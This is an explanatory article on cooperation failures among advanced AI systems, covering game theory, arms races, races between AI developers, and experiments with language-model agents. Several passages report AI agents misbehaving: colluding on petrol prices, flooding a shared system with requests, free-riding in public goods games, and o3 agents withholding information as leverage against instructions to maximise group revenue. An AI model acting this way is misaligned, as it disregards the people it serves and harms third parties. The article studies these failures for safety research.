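# Cooperation failures among transformative AI systems: conflict, coercion and social dilemmas as catastrophic risks

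## What counts as a cooperation failure

In AI risk research, a cooperation failure is an interaction between powerful actors that leaves them all worse off than some other outcome they could have reached. The standard example is a war that ends in roughly the treaty both sides could have signed beforehand. The term comes from a research agenda that Jesse Clifton wrote at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI. Clifton posted the agenda in parts from December 2019 and in full in January 2020.

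*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses "cooperation failure" for potentially catastrophic inefficiencies in interactions between actors who have transformative AI. It names three forms: destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods.

Destructive conflict is the most familiar kind. Two countries claim the same territory and fight over it, and both suffer losses they could have avoided by dividing the land according to their chances of winning. Coercion works through threats. Suppose a criminal group uses AI hacking tools to lock a hospital's records and demands a ransom, the hospital refuses, and the group wipes the records. The hospital has lost its data, and the group has spent effort and risked prosecution for nothing. If the hospital had paid at once, it would be less clear that anything inefficient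 had happened, so coercion fits the list less well than the others. A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone gains if everyone cooperates, yet each may have reason not to. Clifton's example is an arms race in which both states would be better off disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds.

### Transformative AI and the actors who use it

Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in a 2016 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on a system's effect on the world, so a transformative system need not be humanlike.

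The bar for "transformative" AI is very high, and people tend to assume a lower one. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most readers think of the "fourth industrial revolution" that business people talk about. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the original industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars.

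*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. That seems right, and Karnofsky concedes that the definition leaves a lot to individual judgment. The vagueness matters a lot for forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. It matters less for cooperation failures, because wars, extortion and arms races work in much the same way whether or not AI meets the definition, although actors can lose more as they become more powerful.

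Karnofsky's more detailed definition of transformative AI covers systems that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a world-changing technology, and systems that could do most paid jobs. It also covers surveillance or autonomous weapons, if they became advanced enough to drive a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A surveillance system of that kind need not have goals of its own, since somebody else could use it to pursue theirs.

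The actors in a cooperation failure can be autonomous AI systems that negotiate, threaten or fight, or people, firms or states using narrow but powerful AI tools. Clifton deliberately includes both. Much of the earlier long-term work on AI safety concerned unified, agent-like systems, while the researcher Eric Drexler had described a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which people work with many specialised tools. Cooperation can break down in either future because it depends on what the parties want from each other and what they can promise each other. Two governments can still go to war when their weapons obey them perfectly, so a cooperation failure, unlike the danger from a single misaligned system, does not require a machine that fails to do what its operators want.

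### Inefficient outcomes and Nash equilibrium

An outcome is inefficient if every party would prefer some other available outcome. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines costly conflict between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, systems with broadly human-level abilities or better) as inefficiency in this sense, judged by the outcome that actually occurred.

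The disputed territory, an example Clifton adapts from the political scientist Robert Powell, shows how the test works. The territory is worth *d* to each country, the first country wins a war with probability *p*, and war costs each side *c*. On average, fighting gives the first country *pd* − *c* and the second (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. If the territory is worth 100, the first country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and war costs each side 10, then fighting is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second. Splitting the land 60 to 40 instead would leave each better off by 10, and any split that gives the first country more than 50 and less than 70 is better than war for both. If the land cannot be split, they can draw lots at the same odds. Clifton imagines them using a war simulator that both sides trust to pick the winner instead of fighting.

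An efficient outcome can be unfair. If the first country takes all 100 and the second gets nothing, the outcome is still efficient, because any change would leave the first country with less. The definition picks out only waste, which even a completely one-sided outcome may not involve.

Capable actors can end up with an outcome that all of them dislike, partly because their strategies can form a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The players might all do better by changing together, but the equilibrium holds because no single player can bring that about.

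The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual illustration. Two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent (cooperate with the other) or confess (defect). Each cell in the table gives the payoff of the player who picks the row, then that of the player who picks the column, with higher numbers being better.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

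If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same is true for the column player, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium and the only inefficient cell in the table. When only one player defects, the cooperator gets 0, but the outcome is still efficient because every other cell gives the defector less than 4.

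### The conditions for a social dilemma

To say which games count as social dilemmas, Clifton takes over a set of conditions from the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache. They use four payoffs. *R* is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and *P* is the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets *T*, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. A two-player game is a social dilemma if:

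- *R* > *P*, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- *R* > *S*, so that mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector;
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- *T* > *R* or *P* > *S*, or both.

The last condition gives players a reason to defect. Clifton calls *T* − *R* greed, since it is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and *P* − *S* fear, since it is the loss a player avoids by not being the only cooperator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both equal 1. Two other classic games each have only one of the two.

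| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Greed is negative (3 − 4 = −1), so neither gains by defecting if the other is sure to cooperate. Fear is 2, so each does better by defecting if the other defects. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies (those without randomising): both cooperate, or both defect. With these payoffs, a player does better by cooperating only if the chance that the other will cooperate is above two-thirds. Two hunters who would both much rather have the stag can therefore settle on hares because neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

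| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Here greed is 1 and fear is −1, so swerving is the better choice if the other driver is going to hold course. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one driver swerves and gets 1 while the other holds course and gets 4. Both equilibria are efficient. The failure is the crash, which happens when each driver aims for the equilibrium they prefer. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves half the time. They then crash in one meeting out of four and get 2 each on average, whereas they would get 3 each if both always swerved.

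A social dilemma is therefore a pattern of incentives, and it does not always end in a cooperation failure. Stag hunters who trust each other will cooperate, for example. Cooperation can also fail in a game that does not meet all four conditions. In the Chicken game in Clifton's agenda, each player gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. Twice the payoff for both swerving equals the sum of the payoffs when only one swerves, so the game fails the third condition and is not strictly a social dilemma, even though a crash leaves both players far worse off than if both had swerved.

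A single simultaneous move is a poor model of how states or AI systems deal with each other. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) use the same Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken payoffs but extend the conditions to interactions that unfold over time. They treat cooperation as a property of a whole policy, meaning a rule for acting in each situation. They calculate the long-run payoffs when cooperative and defecting policies meet, and check those payoffs against the same inequalities. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) goes further by giving each player separate values of *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*, which is more realistic because the parties to an arms race or a shared fishery rarely stand to gain equally.

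### Fights that are efficient, and cooperation that does harm

Because the definition depends on what the parties themselves prefer, it leaves out some terrible outcomes. In the earlier example of a territory worth 100, suppose the first country hates the second so much that it values the harm war does to its enemy at 60. War is then worth 50 + 60 = 110 to it, more than the whole territory without a fight, so it would reject any settlement over the land. The second country is desperate for peace, but no outcome is better than war for both countries, so the war is not inefficient for them. Much less hatred would also rule out a settlement. If the first country valued the harm at only 25, war would be worth 75 to it, and the second country would never concede more than 70.

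Outsiders may suffer enormously in such a war, and so may the people it is supposedly fought for. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* distinguishes two standards. A conflict can be costly "by our lights", because it destroys things that humans value, without being costly by the lights of the AI systems that fight it. The essay uses the human standard by default, which is surely better for anyone concerned about the damage. The narrower definition is still useful because it helps identify the right remedy. If there is a settlement that all parties prefer to fighting, better bargaining might find it. If there isn't, somebody has to change what the parties want or stop them by force.

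Collusion is the opposite case, in which the parties cooperate successfully and harm others by doing so. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe what looks like an example from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude. This was not a failure for the stations, and even if drivers are counted as parties, most of the loss is a transfer from drivers to stations, which is not waste in the relevant sense. The only waste comes from the trips that drivers gave up because of the price.

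This makes "more cooperation" a doubtful goal unless it is clear who is cooperating with whom. GovAI's summary of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a founding paper for research on AI and cooperation, warns that actors can use cooperative skill to exclude others, and that some cooperative abilities are close to coercive ones. In a 2026 taxonomy of measures against collusion, Idowu and colleagues list telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open challenge. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models in simulated markets, calls this challenge "the boundary problem" when summarizing their work.

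### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Conflict is any inefficient outcome among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is cooperation that we do not want. They leave out cases where we want the agents to cooperate but their interests are completely opposed, because one agent's gain is then always another's loss.

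They use "conflict" much more broadly than usual, to cover not only wars but also overfished lakes and races to the bottom in legislation. They say they chose the word to distinguish these cases from miscoordination. All three of Clifton's forms count as conflict in this sense.

| Case | Clifton | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A war that both sides would have paid to avoid | Destructive conflict | Conflict |
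| An extortionist carries out a threat after the victim refuses | Coercion | Conflict |
| An arms race, or a ruined common fishery | Social dilemma | Conflict |
| Two vehicles follow incompatible road rules and block an ambulance | Inefficient, but none of the three named forms | Miscoordination |
| Pricing software keeps petrol dear | No failure for the stations | Collusion |
| A war that one side prefers to every settlement | Not inefficient | Not conflict, since no outcome is better for both |

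The ambulance comes from an experiment in the same report. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One learned American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned model was following a good rule, and nobody had anything to gain from the blockage.

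The newer classification clearly benefits from having a name for failures among agents that want the same thing. Clifton introduces the three forms with the word "include", so the list was not meant to be complete, but a reader who took it as complete would miss all of these failures. They also persisted after GPT-3.5. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together performed much worse than a single agent given the same total workload, which the paper calls a "curse of coordination".

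Clifton's list separates fights, threats and dilemmas at the top level. Hammond and colleagues separate them one level down, discussing military domains, coercion and social dilemmas as distinct instances of conflict. The distinction matters because the three have different mechanisms and probably need different remedies. A method that deflects threats, for example, may do nothing to prevent overfishing. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 scheme has no threshold of severity. One of its examples is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which is a social dilemma but not a catastrophe. Clifton's agenda concerns losses large enough to matter for the long-run course of civilisation.

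For catastrophic risk, the most useful part of the later scheme may be its distinction between miscoordination and conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They think conflict and collusion could get worse as the systems become more capable, because the agents' own aims diverge from the outcome we want. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 paper on governing groups of AI agents, makes a sharper distinction. It counts only miscoordination as a "proper failure", one that shared standards and better error handling can fix, and treats conflict and collusion as direct consequences of agents maximising their own utility. That describes collusion well but fits conflict less well, because agents that fight a war both would have made concessions to avoid have also failed by their own standards.

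Some cases don't fit either scheme well. In the environment of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), language-model agents can send each other useful information without changing their own payoffs. *T* therefore equals *R* and *P* equals *S*, so neither greed nor fear gives them a reason to withhold it. If they withhold it anyway, the result is inefficient, but it is not a social dilemma, and no one is fighting or making threats. Hammond and colleagues would presumably have to call it conflict because each agent has its own payoff, but the label fits poorly because no agent had a motive to cause the loss.

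Other sources also differ in how they use these terms. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats the overuse of a shared resource as a coordination failure, while Hammond and colleagues classify common-resource problems as conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, which came out of a 2026 workshop on governing multi-agent AI, still lists shared terminology among the field's needs.

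## Social dilemmas: arms races, shared resources and mutual defection

Two states can end up in an arms race that neither wants. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, attributes this to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce a promise to disarm. A state that keeps such a promise while its rival breaks it may face disaster, so it has reason to arm even if it only wants to keep what it has. Arming then makes things worse because many of the ways a state protects itself leave other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British objected that it could only be a weapon for attacking them.

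### Arms races as a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt

An arms race resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma if each state would most like to be the only one armed. Each then builds weapons regardless of what it expects the other to do. The race resembles a Stag Hunt if each state would most like both to disarm, and builds weapons only because it fears that the other is arming. The two can look identical to an outsider, but they need different remedies. Inspections that reassure both sides may be enough to end a Stag Hunt. They achieve nothing by themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, since a state that knew its rival had disarmed would still want to arm.

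Planners can also overlook the cooperative option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compares three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build and have "spent a good deal of money" for nothing. It favours building and, as Jervis points out, never mentions the possibility that neither side builds.

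Robert Jervis expects cooperation to become more likely when its rewards rise, when exploiting the other side brings smaller gains, when mutual defection does more harm, and when each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. He thinks the strongest driver of the security dilemma is how much a state would lose by cooperating when its rival doesn't. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger.

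*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. This seems a fair criticism of the two-by-two tables, which leave out inspection, gradual build-up and any chance to respond. Models in which the players meet repeatedly include some of these features.

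### Shared resources

Shared resources create the same dilemma for larger groups. Suppose ten fleets fish one lake. An extra tonne of fish is worth 1 to the fleet that lands it, but landing it leaves fewer fish to breed and reduces the value of later catches by 3, split equally among the ten fleets. The fleet that took the extra tonne loses only 0.3, so it comes out ahead by 0.7. If all ten fleets do the same, each gains 1 and loses 3. A fleet that holds back on its own gives up 0.7, while the other nine together avoid a loss of 2.7.

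AI agents can overuse a shared computer system. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Each agent had a reason to send requests more often as long as the others did. Anthropic gives no figure for how many jobs would have got through if the agents had taken turns, so the size of the loss is unclear.

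### The race between AI developers

Companies racing to build powerful AI could be in either of Jervis's two games, depending mostly on how dangerous they think a rushed system would be. In a hypothetical case, two companies are close to a transformative system, and each can either test its system thoroughly or rush it by cutting the testing short. Coming first is worth 100, and each company also gets 100 if there is no disaster. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first, and if only one rushes, it always comes first. A thoroughly tested system is safe, but a rushed one has a probability *q* of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing.

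If both are careful, each can expect 100 + 50 = 150. A company that rushes alone can expect (1 − *q*) × 200.

| Expected payoff to a company | *q* = 10% | *q* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 150 | 150 |
| It rushes, the rival is careful | 180 | 120 |
| Both rush | 135 | 90 |
| It is careful, the rival rushes | 90 | 60 |

With a 10 per cent risk, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because rushing is better whatever the rival does. With a 40 per cent risk, it is a Stag Hunt, because a company prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful (150 against 120) and to rush if it expects its rival to rush (90 against 60). The switch between the two games happens at 25 per cent, where rushing alone is worth 150, the same as when both companies are careful.

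The companies may still race when the risk is above 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, being careful is the better choice only if a company is at least about 78 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too. The companies in this example may also disagree about the danger. One that puts the risk at 10 per cent will rush whatever its rival does, and a rival that puts it at 40 per cent will then rush as well, because its own restraint would no longer prevent the disaster.

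That last step assumes that only the first release matters, so a second rushed system adds no danger. Suppose instead that each rushed system carried a separate 40 per cent risk. A company facing a hasty rival would then get 54 by rushing and 60 by being careful, so care would be the better choice whatever its rival did. It therefore matters a great deal whether developers think holding back would make the world any safer once someone else has gone ahead.

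The amount each company stands to lose also matters. If each would lose 400 instead of 100 should the world end, a risk of only 10 per cent would turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Harm to outsiders affects the companies' choices only if they care about it or a law makes them pay for it. A race can therefore remain a Prisoner's Dilemma for the companies at a risk the public would never accept.

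A company that is far enough ahead can test thoroughly and still come first, so it loses less by being the only careful one. Jervis describes a similar argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the American margin was large enough that a Russian lead in the race would not endanger the country, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe almost certain. He also warns that a state that is safe because it is stronger than the others can exploit them, so a lead may well alarm everyone who is behind.

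### When repetition sustains cooperation

In the games so far, the players meet only once. Players who expect to meet again can make cooperation worthwhile by threatening to withdraw it. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. It can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose both players follow a strategy called Grim, in which each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

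A player who always cooperates gets *R* in every round, for a total of *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + …, which equals *R*/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, for a total of *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

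With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier (*T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 1), the right-hand side is 1/3, so two players who follow Grim have no reason to defect if there is at least a one-in-three chance of another round.

The sucker's payoff *S* drops out because the calculation assumes that the other player starts by cooperating, which a real player can't be sure of. Suppose δ is 1/2 and each player chooses between Grim and always defecting. Over the whole game, two Grim players get 6 each and two defectors get 2 each. When a Grim player meets a defector, the defector gets 5 and the Grim player gets 1. These are Stag Hunt payoffs. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* makes the general point that strategies which produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma in effect turn it into a Stag Hunt, with defection as the safe but wasteful choice. Repetition makes cooperation possible,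 but the players still have to trust each other enough to begin. At δ = 1/2, Grim is the better choice only if the other player is at least 50 per cent likely to be playing it too. At δ = 0.9, a chance of one in 18 is enough.

People behave roughly as this would suggest, once they have had some practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and about 157,000 choices. By their seventh repeated game, 49 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round if δ was high enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 14 per cent if it wasn't. Dal Bó and Fréchette also estimated that, with payoffs equivalent to the ones used here after rescaling, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 per cent increased first-round cooperation only from 49 to 62 per cent in people's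 first repeated game, but from 20 to 81 per cent by their fifteenth.

This is not very reassuring about a race for transformative AI. If the winner gains a lasting advantage, there may be no later round in which to punish it, and δ is then close to zero for the decision that matters most. Developers who expect a long series of releases, each giving only a temporary lead, have much more to lose by breaking an agreement.

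### Speed, copies and large numbers

Punishment also has to come soon enough to deter. If the other side takes *k* rounds to notice a defection, the defector collects *T* in each of them, and the condition becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With the same payoffs, δ must be at least 0.33 if the other side responds after one round, 0.90 if it takes ten, and 0.99 if it takes a hundred. If an agent acts many times a second and a person reads the logs once a day, the agent could defect for a very large number of rounds before the person notices.

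Speed does no harm by itself if the other side can observe and respond just as fast. Shorter rounds even help, because punishment comes sooner and the discount factor δ is closer to 1. But speed can undermine cooperation when observations are unreliable. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) cites a result by Sannikov and Skrzypacz that two firms trying to collude by restricting output cannot sustain any collusion if they adjust output very frequently and see only noisy signals.

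Copying makes it harder to punish the right party. A trader with a bad record on a site like eBay can leave and return under a new name, so no punishment can leave that trader worse off than a newcomer. Wolitzky describes one remedy, which is to make newcomers trade on poor terms at first, though this also hurts honest newcomers. AI agents are an extreme case. Anthropic notes that they enter a market with no reputation to lose, and that an operator can fork an agent (run a second copy from the same point) or repurpose it at will. The obvious answer is to punish whoever runs the agents, but this requires identifying them.

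Copies also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously, which sharply reduced their total rewards. A more varied group might have included some agents that kept cooperating and gave the others a reason to start cooperating again. Anthropic reports no figures for this experiment, so it's hard to say how much the agents lost or how often this happened.

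Wolitzky shows that if all players can see what the others do, the discount factor δ needed for cooperation doesn't depend on the size of the group. Large groups have more trouble when players see only a total, such as the level of pollution in a lake. If each player's action is somewhat noisy, the chance that one player tips the total past a given threshold falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of players. Suppose δ is 0.99, so that the whole future is worth about 100 rounds' payoff. Ignoring constants, a player among 10,000 has about one chance in 100 of triggering the punishment, so the threat is worth about one round's payoff. Among a million players, it's worth about a tenth of that.

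Punishing the whole group whenever the total falls short is worse still, because noise alone would repeatedly trigger the punishment and destroy the gains it was meant to protect. In Wolitzky's survey, cooperation sustained only by collective punishment needs the discount factor δ to approach 1 almost exponentially fast as the group grows, which he considers extremely restrictive. A better approach is to collect information about individuals that grows with the group, for example through a rating system that records each player's conduct. AI agents might be easier to monitor in this way than people, since a computer can log everything they do, but the logs help only if the other parties can see and trust them.

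### How language models play

Research on how language models handle such situations began with simple economic games. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents drew on a shared resource. Smaller models usually depleted it.

In public goods games, players decide how much to put into a shared pool instead of how much to take out. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each per round for 15 rounds. The tokens that agents contributed to a pool were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the agents in it. With all seven in the same pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed, so it always earned more by keeping its tokens, although the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything. Each round, the agents could also choose to join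 a group whose members could reward or fine each other at their own expense.

Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing five tokens or fewer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode 69 per cent of the time, and its stated reason in one case was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning across six cooperation and punishment games, and likewise found that the reasoning models cooperated less.

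Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' results do not establish that reasoning itself makes models selfish, and the problem may be instability as much as selfishness. All the reasoning models they tested came from OpenAI, and two of the five configurations had only one run. When they turned up the reasoning setting on a single model, o3-mini, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. At the highest setting, however, free-riding returned in 30 per cent of decisions, and the agents earned less than the 40 tokens a round they would have had if nobody had contributed or fined anyone.

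*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (April 2026) tested models in the setting described earlier, in which agents lose nothing by sharing information. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds, each holding information that the others needed for their tasks, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. Agents that asked for everything they needed and answered every request could complete about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 79 per cent of that total, Claude Sonnet 4 65 per cent, o3-mini 50 per cent and the more capable o3 only 17 per cent.

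To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request for them, o3 agents reached 95 per cent of the maximum output, so they were able to ask for information and finish tasks. When the system made all the requests and the agents only had to answer, they reached 15 per cent. In their private notes, o3 agents often wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip". A bonus of 10 per cent of a task's value for each piece of information sent nearly tripled their output, to about half of the maximum.

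The evidence of deliberate withholding is strong for o3 but weaker for o3-mini. The o3-mini agents answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game, yet their output fell from 50 to 17 per cent of the maximum when the system made the requests automatically. Perhaps the number of automatic requests overwhelmed them. The paper's title also claims more than its data support, since general capability had almost no correlation with performance across the eight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, performed best.

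The most recent of these studies, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026), added a shared catastrophe. Each of six players started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. When *p* is below one-half, the group does best by contributing nothing. When *p* is higher, the group does best by reaching exactly 120, for instance with 20 units from each player. Everyone contributing nothing is still an equilibrium at high risk, which makes the game much like a Stag Hunt.

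Five models played against copies of themselves at 11 levels of risk. The table shows the average share of the best achievable payoff that each model lost.

| Model | Payoff lost | Games reaching the target | Main reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21% | 100% | Paid when the risk was too low to justify it |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 70% | Paid when the risk was too low to justify it |
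| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 98% | Paid when the risk was too low to justify it |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 2% | Stopped paying in the last round |
| Grok 4.20 | 80% | 100% | Kept paying after reaching the target |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both avoided the catastrophe every time, but Grok's groups gave up most of what they were trying to protect. Four of the five models contributed about as much when the risk was zero as when it was high, although contributing at zero risk could benefit nobody. Risk aversion could explain contributing at low risk, but not at zero risk. When the researchers asked which strategy earned more, several models gave mostly correct answers but then contributed the same amount as before.

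A habit like this works only if the other players share it. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, because nearly every player contributed exactly 2 units per round. When the researchers replaced one player with Qwen3-235B, which tends to contribute nothing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 contributed more than they needed to, so they could absorb the shortfall.

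### From small games to high stakes

Games like these are useful because researchers can calculate the best outcome and see exactly where the players fall short of it, which no one could do for a real arms race. The games can also show that a reassuring result has a less reassuring cause. Some models kept paying even at zero risk, so a developer who had tested them only at high risk would have wrongly thought they were responding sensibly to danger.

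We can't infer from these experiments how often an AI system would defect when a country's security is at stake. The models lose nothing real, and a single sentence in the prompt can change what they do. When Huynh and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own final cash payoff mattered, its average contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, with the wording otherwise identical. States and companies will give their agents such instructions, so an agent's behaviour under a neutral prompt may be a poor guide to what it does for a client who wants to win.

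The timing of the games is also artificial. Huynh and colleagues told the players how many rounds there would be, which gave selfish players a reason to defect at the end that they would not have in a rivalry with no fixed end. Each game also started afresh. In the data that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, human participants responded only weakly to the prospect of future rounds until they had played several repeated games. Language models might also behave differently with more experience.

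Companies will also choose which agents to keep, probably by how well they perform against the competition. Huynh and colleagues used their results to simulate populations in which agents copy whichever models earn more. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, because the agent that contributes least always earns more than the others in its group, even if the whole group does worse. With a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, groups selected this way reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random. In populations of at least seven or eight, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A race between two or three leading developers, or between two great powers, looks more like the population of six.

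## Why rational actors fight: private information and promises that cannot be enforced

War is harder to explain than an arms race. The players in a Prisoner's Dilemma choose separately, but countries on the brink of war can negotiate, and they know that fighting will destroy some of what they are fighting over. Both would do better to agree on the result that a war would probably produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why they may still fight: each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't, and neither can be sure that the other will keep its promises. Much of the later writing on war involving AI systems starts from these two reasons.

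### The bargaining range

In the territorial dispute described earlier, countries A and B contest land worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10, so fighting is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Both sides would do better than war under any split that gives A between 50 and 70, and these splits make up the bargaining range.

More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B. The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war then runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. Its width is *a* + *b*, so it widens as war becomes more destructive and narrows with hatred of the kind described earlier.

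Some popular explanations of war fail because there is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. A and B both expect to gain something from a war, but each could gain more without one, so expecting to profit doesn't explain why they fight. The lack of a world government to stop them explains why they are able to fight, but not why they would lose 20 between them to get a result they could have had without that loss.

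The argument assumes that neither side likes gambling for high stakes, that they can divide the prize at any point, and that each country acts as a single decision-maker. Fearon sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice.

### Private information and bluffing

Now suppose that B's cost of war is either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. If B's cost is 10, fighting is worth 30 to it, so it will accept any demand up to 70. If its cost is 30, fighting is worth only 10, so it will accept any demand up to 90.

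| A's demand | If B's cost is 10 | If B's cost is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 | B accepts, A gets 70 |
| 90 | B fights, A can expect 50 | B accepts, A gets 90 |

If *q* is the probability that B's cost is high, a demand for 90 gives A an average of 90*q* + 50(1 − *q*), or 50 + 40*q*. This is more than 70 when *q* is above one-half. If A thinks the high cost is 60 per cent likely, it can expect 74 from the larger demand, so it will make that demand and accept a 40 per cent chance of war, even though it knows that a demand for 70 would certainly keep the peace.

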